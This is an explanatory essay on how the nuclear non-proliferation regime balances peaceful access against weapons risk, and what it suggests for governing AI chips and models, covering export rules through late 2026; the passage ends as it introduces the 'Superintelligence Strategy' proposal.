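# Sharing peaceful technology while controlling its dangerous uses: the nuclear regime and its bearing on AI

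## The nuclear and AI background

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and military or otherwise destructive uses. Nuclear technology is the best-known example. Reactors generate electricity, but some of the plants that serve them can also make the explosive material for a bomb. States that hold such a technology have to decide who else may have it and on what conditions. For nuclear technology, they have developed a body of treaties, inspections and export rules known as the nuclear non-proliferation regime. The regime centres on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty combines a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons with a promise of access to peaceful nuclear energy.

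Governments now face a similar decision about artificial intelligence. A capable AI model can help a chemist design a drug or a programmer find a flaw in software, and the same abilities can help someone make a poison or break into a network. A few companies make the best chips and models, and much of the world depends on them for access. Some researchers have therefore looked to older agreements for guidance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls, and draws lessons for agreements on AI.

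### From uranium ore to fuel or weapon

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in mass. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, and only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235, and enrichment is the process of raising that share.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes the usual way to enrich uranium. A conversion plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and operators feed the gas into centrifuges, cylinders that rotate at high speed. Because uranium-238 is about one percent heavier than uranium-235, the spinning drives more of the uranium-238 to the outer edge. Two streams leave the machine, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. The gain is small, so engineers connect many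 centrifuges into a cascade in which each stage passes richer gas to the next. A fabrication plant then turns the enriched gas into uranium dioxide powder and presses it into fuel pellets.

How enriched the uranium becomes depends on where the operator stops. The uranium in nuclear weapons is generally more than 90 percent uranium-235, according to the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The other figures below come from the Department of Energy.

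| Share of uranium-235 | Usual name | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | Raw material for enrichment |
| 3–5% | Low-enriched uranium | Nearly all commercial power reactors |
| 5–19.75% | High-assay low-enriched uranium | Most advanced reactor designs |
| Above 20% | Highly enriched uranium | Naval reactors, some research reactors, weapons |
| Above 90% | Weapon-grade uranium | Weapons |

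An operator can move down this table without a new kind of machine, because the same enrichment technology can make either low-enriched or highly enriched uranium, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. By NTI's figures, a first-generation weapon would take about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, or more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Most of the enrichment work goes into turning natural uranium into reactor-grade uranium, so a state with a working fuel plant can already do most of the work needed to enrich uranium for a bomb. The planned shift to fuel enriched to just under 20 percent would leave even less work to do. The National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023) found that wider use of such fuel could add to the risk of proliferation, since it is more attractive as weapons material than today's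 fuel.

A second route to a weapon uses plutonium, which forms inside a reactor as it runs. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025), American operators must replace fuel about every 18 to 24 months, and the spent fuel is roughly 95 percent uranium, 1 percent plutonium and 4 percent fission products, the fragments of split atoms. These fragments are so radioactive that they make the plutonium hard to steal or handle.

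Reprocessing removes that protection. Workers dissolve the spent fuel in nitric acid, extract the uranium and plutonium with organic solvents, and convert each into an oxide powder. Commercial plants all use some version of this technique, known as PUREX. The Congressional Research Service lists five countries with the facilities for it: France, India, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom. The separated plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or warheads.

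Charles D. Ferguson, writing as a fellow of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argues that plutonium from power reactors can be used in bombs, although supporters of reprocessing have sometimes claimed it is too impure. He accepts that long irradiation leaves the plutonium with more of the isotopes that give off heat and stray neutrons, and that those neutrons can set off a weapon too early. But he writes that a bomb that went off too early would still typically yield about one kiloton, with a radius of destruction about a third of that at Hiroshima. A military might find such an unreliable weapon useless, but a terrorist group probably would not.

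Enrichment and reprocessing are the sensitive steps because they can produce material usable in a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, uses the term "direct use material" for anything that can be made into an explosive without further enrichment or irradiation. This includes separated plutonium and uranium enriched to 20 percent or above. Mining, conversion and the making of ordinary uranium fuel produce no direct use material. Two joint committees of the US National Academies and the Russian Academy of Sciences concluded that a country that builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant, even purely to secure its fuel supply, also acquires the means to make weapons material.

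### Why a reactor with foreign fuel is less sensitive

A state can have nuclear power without an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It can buy a reactor, import fuel at 3 to 5 percent enrichment, and leave the plutonium in the spent fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018), a fact sheet with updates to May 2025, adds that the world has more enrichment capacity than its reactors need, and that a state with a small programme pays less for imported fuel than for a plant that costs billions of dollars.

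Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, is the standard example. Shortly before the reactor was first loaded with fuel in 2010, PBS's *Russia set to provide fuel for Iranian nuclear power plant* reported that Russia had built it and would supply its fuel, that Iran had signed a contract to return the spent fuel, and that IAEA inspectors would monitor the site. The American Nuclear Society's *Iran's commercial reactor is not the problem* quotes Ivan Oelrich, an American arms-control analyst, as saying that the Russians were "in effect leasing the fuel". The US State Department said, in a statement reproduced by the Washington Institute, that Bushehr was not a proliferation risk and showed that Iran did not need its own enrichment. American concern centred on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

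A paper in the collection of Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, raises a serious objection to this ranking. It points out that power reactors of this type consume large amounts of lightly enriched uranium and discharge large amounts of fuel containing plutonium. A bomb-maker with an enrichment or reprocessing plant could use both, and the paper questions the old assumption that inspectors or intelligence agencies would always notice such a plant. A reactor is still less sensitive than an enrichment plant, but its low risk depends on the absence of enrichment and reprocessing plants, including secret ones.

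The type of reactor also matters. India obtained the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion from Cirus, a modest-sized research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied the first batch of heavy water, the liquid that slowed the reactor's neutrons. Ferguson writes that India could separate the plutonium because knowledge of reprocessing had spread through American programmes for peaceful cooperation.

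### What the NPT requires, and of whom

The treaty divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles, five of which matter most for access to nuclear technology.

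Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Under these safeguards, the agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that the material does not go into weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though they can offer selected facilities for inspection. No party to the treaty may provide a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process or produce it, unless the material will be under safeguards.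 Safeguards must avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties "to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", provided they exercise it "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". All parties undertake to facilitate, and have the right to join in, "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful ends. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful applications, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing by name, and governments still dispute how far the right extends to them.

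Article VI commits every party to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, although most of the burden falls on those with nuclear arsenals. The article contains no timetable.

The treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the UN members outside it. North Korea says it left in 2003, but some parties do not recognise its withdrawal. Article X allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

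### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, before the treaty, to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and limit its military use. The agency supports nuclear power, nuclear safety, and the use of nuclear techniques in medicine and agriculture. Its inspectors also verify what states declare, using measurements, seals, cameras and environmental samples, to detect the diversion of nuclear material early enough for others to react.

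Wasil and colleagues describe how the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, 178 as of 2024, run it. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats: 13 for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 for states that the full membership elects to two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The agency cannot punish a state itself, but the Board can refer a case to the UN Security Council if it concludes that a state has broken its obligations. The Council can then impose sanctions or resort to military action.

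Its reach has other limits. A standard safeguards agreement centres on the material and activities that a state declares, and a state may hide others. An optional supplement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more information and wider access. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 143 such protocols in force in October 2024. Each state, rather than the IAEA, is responsible for guarding its nuclear material against theft.

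### From monopoly to deadlock

The main events that later arguments refer to are these:

- 1945: The United States built and used the first nuclear weapons, and no other state had any.
- 1946: It proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities and failed to win Soviet agreement.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tested a bomb and ended the monopoly.
- 1953: President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his Atoms for Peace speech, which the National Academies' *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) credits with shaping American policy for a generation.
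- 1957: The IAEA came into being.
- 1968: The NPT opened for signature.
- 1970: The NPT entered into force.
- 1974: India exploded its device.
- 1977: President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely.
- 1995: The parties extended the NPT without a time limit.
- 2002: An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran.
- 2003: North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT.
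- 2004: By this year it was clear that the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.
- 2015: Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions.
- 2018: The United States left that agreement.
- May 2026: The eleventh NPT review conference ended without an agreed document.

Parties hold a review conference about every five years. The 2026 conference ended without agreement. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, wrote four drafts and did not put the last one forward for adoption. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to divisions over Iran. The American delegate accused Iran of refusing inspectors access and of stockpiling uranium enriched to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran's delegate condemned the American and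 Israeli attacks on his country and accused the United States, the United Kingdom and France of breaking their own duty to disarm. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) shows that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed to agree on substance, so the last agreed outcome dates from 2010. The treaty's obligations remain in force, and the next conference is due in 2031.

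### Chips, models and access

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. To train a model, a developer feeds it very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, billions of them or more, until its outputs improve. Training the most capable models, called frontier models, takes many thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and running it for one user takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. They can also train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

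Developers give others access to AI models in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the provider can set conditions, watch for misuse or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users then need no permission and can keep their data on their own systems, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

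As of late 2026, the American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, make the most capable models and offer them mainly as hosted services. Chinese companies, including Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, publish the strongest open-weight models.

Hosted access resembles the fuel arrangement at Bushehr, since the supplier keeps the sensitive item and can stop deliveries. Advanced chips, like centrifuges, are scarce physical objects that few can make, although a chip can do almost any kind of computing and a centrifuge does only one job. Published weights have no good nuclear counterpart because, unlike plutonium, they can be copied at almost no cost and without the original owner losing anything.

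The larger difference is that no treaty like the NPT gives states a right to AI or obliges them to accept inspection of its use. Wasil and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found that international work had concentrated on defining the risks and setting voluntary standards. They suggested that a future agreement might attract members through benefit sharing, which means deliberately widening access to a technology's benefits beyond what the market does. The IAEA already shares benefits by helping its members with peaceful nuclear energy.

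### Four positions and four questions

Views on who should have access to a dual-use technology fall into four broad positions:

- The few states that already have the sensitive technology should keep it, and sell others only its products or its less dangerous parts.
- Access for peaceful purposes is every state's right, and suppliers may not withhold it at their discretion.
- Suppliers should grant access in exchange for restraint, such as a promise not to build weapons and consent to inspection.
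- States should own the sensitive technology in common, so that no single government controls it.

Each position has had advocates in the nuclear debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (October 2012) lists a 2004 American proposal to leave enrichment and reprocessing with the states that already had them, and a 2003 IAEA proposal for internationally owned fuel centres. The first version of the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a 2006 American plan, offered reliable fuel to states that renounced both technologies. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) claimed an inalienable right to a full national fuel cycle. Policies often mix these positions. The 2004 American proposal was partly an exchange, because it also contained fuel guarantees for states that gave up the option of having their own plants.

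The positions differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether peaceful assistance makes it easier for a state to build weapons. If it does not, there is much less reason to keep the technology with a few suppliers. The second is whether suppliers deliver the benefits they promise and whether those benefits secure restraint, since any exchange of one for the other depends on both. The third is whether inspectors can tell peaceful uses from dangerous ones. A right to the technology that excludes weapons, or a promise not to build them, means little if nobody can check it. The fourth is how long suppliers can keep control before other states learn to make the technology themselves, because after that suppliers have nothing left to withhold or trade.

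## The case for keeping sensitive technology with a few suppliers

Those who would keep enrichment plants or advanced chips with a few suppliers argue that equipment outlasts the intentions of the government that bought it, so a supplier has to consider future governments as well as the present one. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967, when the Shah was an American ally. The 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power, and it inherited the reactor.

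On this view, promises offer limited protection because a buyer can keep them until its enrichment plant is running and then withdraw from the NPT, as Article X permits. The supplier could ask for the plant back but could hardly enforce the request, and the buyer's engineers would keep what they had learned.

Trager (2022) makes the remaining argument, about lethal autonomous weapons, in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. He argues that once these weapons have spread, destroying them and suppressing the know-how may be much harder than keeping them from some actors would have been at the start. He adds that if even one powerful state lets them spread, they will spread widely, so no government can contain them alone. Since some powerful states will probably refuse to give them up, he suggests authorising a small number of states to develop and even stockpile them.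 This privilege would give those states a reason to police everyone else, and security guarantees could reassure the states that went without.

Keeping sensitive technology with a few suppliers denies it to honest buyers as well as dishonest ones. Defenders of the policy reply that honest buyers can still purchase reactors and fuel, or use an AI model as a hosted service, and so lose little except independence. But many buyers care most about independence, and some call the supplier groups cartels. Denial also fails if a refused buyer can go to another seller. Suppliers have made most of their arrangements since 1946 to prevent this.

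### The American monopoly in law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the strictest version of the policy. It gave the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also created a class of secret information called restricted data, which covered weapons design, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power.

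The United States offered foreign governments nothing, so they had no conditions to accept. The Act barred any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The bar also applied to allies such as Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb under an agreement with the United States. The Act cut Britain off, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

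Congress replaced the law in 1954 with one that allowed nuclear trade under agreements between governments. Other countries soon had reactors and equipment to sell too, and from then on control depended on what the sellers could agree on.

### The Zangger Committee's trigger list

Article III of the NPT makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports but does not list the equipment it covers. In 1971 a group of exporting states began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list.

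The Zangger Committee published a list in 1974 of nuclear materials, reactors and their main components, and equipment for fuel fabrication, enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production. Officials call it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The committee works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Each government applies the list through its own export licences.

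To receive a listed item, a country outside the NPT had to promise not to use it for a nuclear explosive, to accept IAEA safeguards on the material involved, and to pass the item on only to a recipient that accepted the same terms. These conditions applied only to the item and the material involved, so a country could open an imported reactor to inspectors while running an uninspected plant of its own nearby.

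### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 persuaded the main exporters that the list was too weak. Seven of them began meeting in London the next year, including France, which had joined neither the NPT nor the Zangger Committee. The IAEA received the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* on 11 January 1978, in letters from governments on both sides of the Cold War, including Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The guidelines covered technology, meaning designs and know-how, as well as equipment.

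The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments. It has its own trigger list, and in 1992 it added a second list of industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. Each government still decides on its own exports. Changes to the guidelines need unanimous consent, so any member can block a stricter or looser rule.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's current *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) require a buyer of anything on the trigger list to formally rule out any use in a nuclear explosive and to protect the material and facilities against theft. To pass the item on, the buyer must obtain the same assurances from the recipient and, for the most sensitive goods, the original supplier's consent. Even if the buyer meets all these conditions, a supplier should refuse the sale unless satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppliers may also add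 their own conditions.

Since April 1992, the group's most important condition of supply has been that a non-nuclear-weapon state must have an agreement in force that puts all the nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards, whoever supplied it. This closed a gap in the Zangger Committee's terms, which had let a state buy a reactor under inspection while keeping another plant uninspected. The condition does not apply to contracts made before it, or to sales essential to the safe operation of an existing plant. The group also exempted India in 2008.

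Under the guidelines, if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and buyer should work out another means of verification. If the buyer rejects those measures, it should let the supplier take back the items it sold and any listed items derived from them. If the IAEA's Board finds a state in breach, the suppliers hold an extraordinary meeting within a month to compare policies and decide on a response. Each government, or the UN Security Council, still decides whether to stop deliveries.

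### Enrichment and reprocessing sales

For three decades the group had no firm test for selling the two technologies that can produce weapons material. Under the text the IAEA (2003) circulated, suppliers were expected only to exercise restraint and to encourage buyers to accept an alternative to a purely national plant. In February 2004, as A.Q. Khan's sales became public, President George W. Bush proposed confining both technologies to states that already had full-scale, working plants.

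The group could not agree to that. It settled in 2011 on criteria that any state could in principle meet, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) circulated the revised text on behalf of members that included Argentina, Brazil and China. To qualify, a buyer must at least:

- belong to the NPT and comply fully with it;
- have no serious breach of its safeguards agreement before the IAEA's Board, and no outstanding demand from the Board for further cooperation;
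- follow the group's guidelines itself and report to the Security Council that it has effective export controls;
- sign an agreement with the supplier that excludes explosive use, keeps safeguards in place permanently and covers resale;
- protect the plant to an agreed standard;
- commit itself to IAEA safety standards.

The recipient country must also have the Additional Protocol in force, which gives inspectors wider access. Until it does, it can instead use a regional system of nuclear accounting approved by the IAEA's Board. This clause suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency.

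For an enrichment plant, the supplier should also seek a legally binding promise that the plant will never produce uranium enriched above 20 percent, and should design it, as far as practicable, so that it cannot. For established methods such as the centrifuge, the supplier should avoid sharing design and manufacturing knowledge and provide the machines under conditions that prevent copying, which engineers call a black box. The buyer can run the plant but cannot build another, so a government that later expelled the inspectors would still depend on the supplier for new machines.

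Unlike Bush's proposal, which would have divided states by what they already owned, the 2011 guidelines divide them by conduct. Every state that meets the criteria is eligible for enrichment technology, and the special terms must be consistent with Article IV of the NPT. Suppliers keep their monopoly on the knowledge to make enrichment machines, but a well-behaved buyer can obtain the machines' output and, in principle, the machines themselves. This is closer to an exchange of access for restraint than to pure denial.

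### The Australia Group

Chemical and biological weapons are harder to control through export restrictions than nuclear weapons, because their ingredients have far more civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes, but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. After UN investigators found in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, it emerged that Iraq had obtained much of the material through ordinary trade. Several governments tightened their export controls, but their lists of restricted items differed, so Australia invited them to a meeting in Brussels in 1985 to align the lists.

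The Australia Group now has more than 40 participants and decides by consensus. Its lists cover chemicals used to make weapons, equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors and fermenters, and dangerous microbes and toxins. Like the nuclear groups, it has no treaty of its own, and its members issue or refuse licences under national law.

Buyers face lighter demands than in the nuclear case. A licensing authority can ask who will use the goods and for what, and can require the buyer to promise not to resell them without permission. The group does not require inspection of a buyer's whole chemical or biological industry as a condition of sale, and relies more on discipline among sellers. When one member refuses an export, it informs the others, and they agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This no-undercut rule is aimed at buyers who are refused by one seller and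 then try another.

### American chip controls from 2022 to 2024

The AI version of the policy concentrates on chips. Algorithms and know-how spread easily, whereas compute is physical and comes from a narrow, specialised supply chain, as Egan (2025) explains in *Global Compute and National Security*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. The United States has also reduced its dependence on agreement with other suppliers through its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, including the AI chips that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan.

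A single agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, writes and applies these rules. Its first broad controls came on 7 October 2022. The Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises them as covering advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chip-making equipment. Exporters needed a licence to send these items to China. The Bureau usually presumed that it would refuse, so a Chinese buyer could promise little that would help it qualify.

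The 2022 rule applied to chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections. A revision in October 2023 dropped the connection test, added a measure of performance relative to chip size and extended the licence requirement to more countries where chips might be diverted. It also covered exports anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage.

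In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that supplies it with data, to its controls. The same rule revised the definition of an advanced chip, which covers logic chips made with 16 or 14 nanometre technology or smaller and some kinds of memory (Holland & Knight, 2024). By then the controls covered the finished processor, the memory it needs and the machines that make both.

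### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries and the limits on each.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
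|---|---|---|
| Close US allies | Almost no restrictions | Permitted under strict cybersecurity standards |
| Most other countries | Caps on quantity, and a ban on the very largest data centres | Only for companies with headquarters in the allied group |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps for the middle group used Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. A company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Large cloud companies that met security and reporting standards could exceed the cap, but they could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 percent across the group. American companies also had to keep most of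 their advanced chips at home.

The control on weights was new. It applied to models trained with very large amounts of computing, unless the developer had published the weights. It resembled nuclear controls on plutonium in that the supplier tried to control the dangerous product as well as the plant that makes it.

According to Carnegie, the officials who wrote the rule assumed that scaling up computing power, data and use would bring major advances in AI over the next decade. They wanted the largest clusters and most powerful systems to stay in the United States and a few allied countries, but still wanted most commercial sales to go ahead. Egan would similarly keep frontier training with the United States and its closest allies and supply smaller amounts of compute to partners elsewhere.

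A cap on chips has to change every year, whereas the enrichment levels that matter for a bomb depend on physics and have not changed since 1945. By the estimate Egan cites, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so a cap can at most preserve a lead and cannot reserve any particular ability for long. The diffusion rule reflected this, since the size of data centre it prohibited was due to rise each year.

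Carnegie supported the three-group structure but found several faults in it. The allied group left out Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The rule mentioned no way for a country to move up, which encouraged the belief that the policy would exclude poorer countries permanently. The licence-free allowance was high enough for a buyer to gather a large stock of chips through shell companies, so Carnegie proposed cutting it to about 300 H100s.

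Carnegie also considered a full American monopoly and rejected it. The United States would struggle to supply enough electricity for the data centres its companies want, so it needs sites in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. Japan and the Netherlands control much of the equipment for making chips, and if Washington shut them out they might stop cooperating on controls against China. Buyers with no other source would have a strong reason to help China build a rival industry. These practical objections to denying chips to friendly countries do little to weaken the case for denying them to adversaries.

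### Withdrawal and the sale of H200s

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, shortly before companies had to comply. The older controls on China and about 40 other countries remained, and the administration negotiated large chip deals with individual governments, notably the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

It then relaxed the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200, a more capable version of the H100, and for equivalent and weaker chips. Exporters must meet certain conditions to qualify, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026) lists the main ones. Shipments to China and Macau may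 not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the testing must take place in the United States, and that the Bureau still presumes it will refuse a license for the same chips when they reach China from a third country. The day before the rule was published, President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, defined in similar terms. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they must pass through a laboratory in the United States, so the duty can give the US Treasury a share of each sale to China.

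Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the change in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). He argued that controls should evolve with the technology and that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. His position departs from the argument for denial, because a chip in a Chinese data centre will keep working whatever happens to the conditions of its sale.

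The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports House Foreign Affairs Committee figures for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. It is unclear how many of the approved chips arrived, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

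### The rules in force in December 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that export controls did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the user.

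A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to end this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

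The rule measures significance by total processing performance, a score based on how many operations a chip performs per second and the length of the numbers it works with. The threshold is 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts to about 750 H100s or H200s. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among connected sites. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those used by online shops.

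Data centres therefore have to tell their suppliers who their customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the supplier must obtain information about who owns or controls those customers, and that if the data centre will not provide it, the Bureau presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The check also covers whom the customers serve, because a licence may be needed if a customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

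The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies. Carnegie had warned in 2025 that smugglers would move from controlled countries to others, perhaps in Latin America, and that officials would have to keep extending the list.

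The new rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights. Its legal basis has gaps. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress to regulate rented computing. The Bureau now maintains that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, which would mean that business many companies had thought legal was unlawful. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the Bureau will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not amount to a ban.

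Congress may go further than the administration. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. According to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced processors. The third bill, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

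### Developers that restrict their own models

Now that the control on model weights is gone, the developer of a closed American model largely decides who may use it. Two companies have held back capabilities for finding and exploiting software flaws.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave partners access so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic chose the recipients, and no treaty or export rule entitled other organisations to access.

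In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework. Paying customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while only a small group of testers got the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access over time. The arrangement resembles a black-box enrichment plant, since the customer gets most of the output while the supplier keeps the sensitive part.

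Hosted access gives these companies more control than any nuclear exporter has, since they can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a reactor stays with the buyer. But each company can restrain only itself. AI developers have no equivalent of the Australia Group's no-undercut rule, so if one refuses a customer, a competitor has no obligation to ask why before accepting that customer.

### Non-proliferation in "Superintelligence Strategy"

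The fullest proposal to treat AI like weapons material is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The strategy combines deterrence between great powers, economic and military competition, and non-proliferation, which here means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and rogue states.

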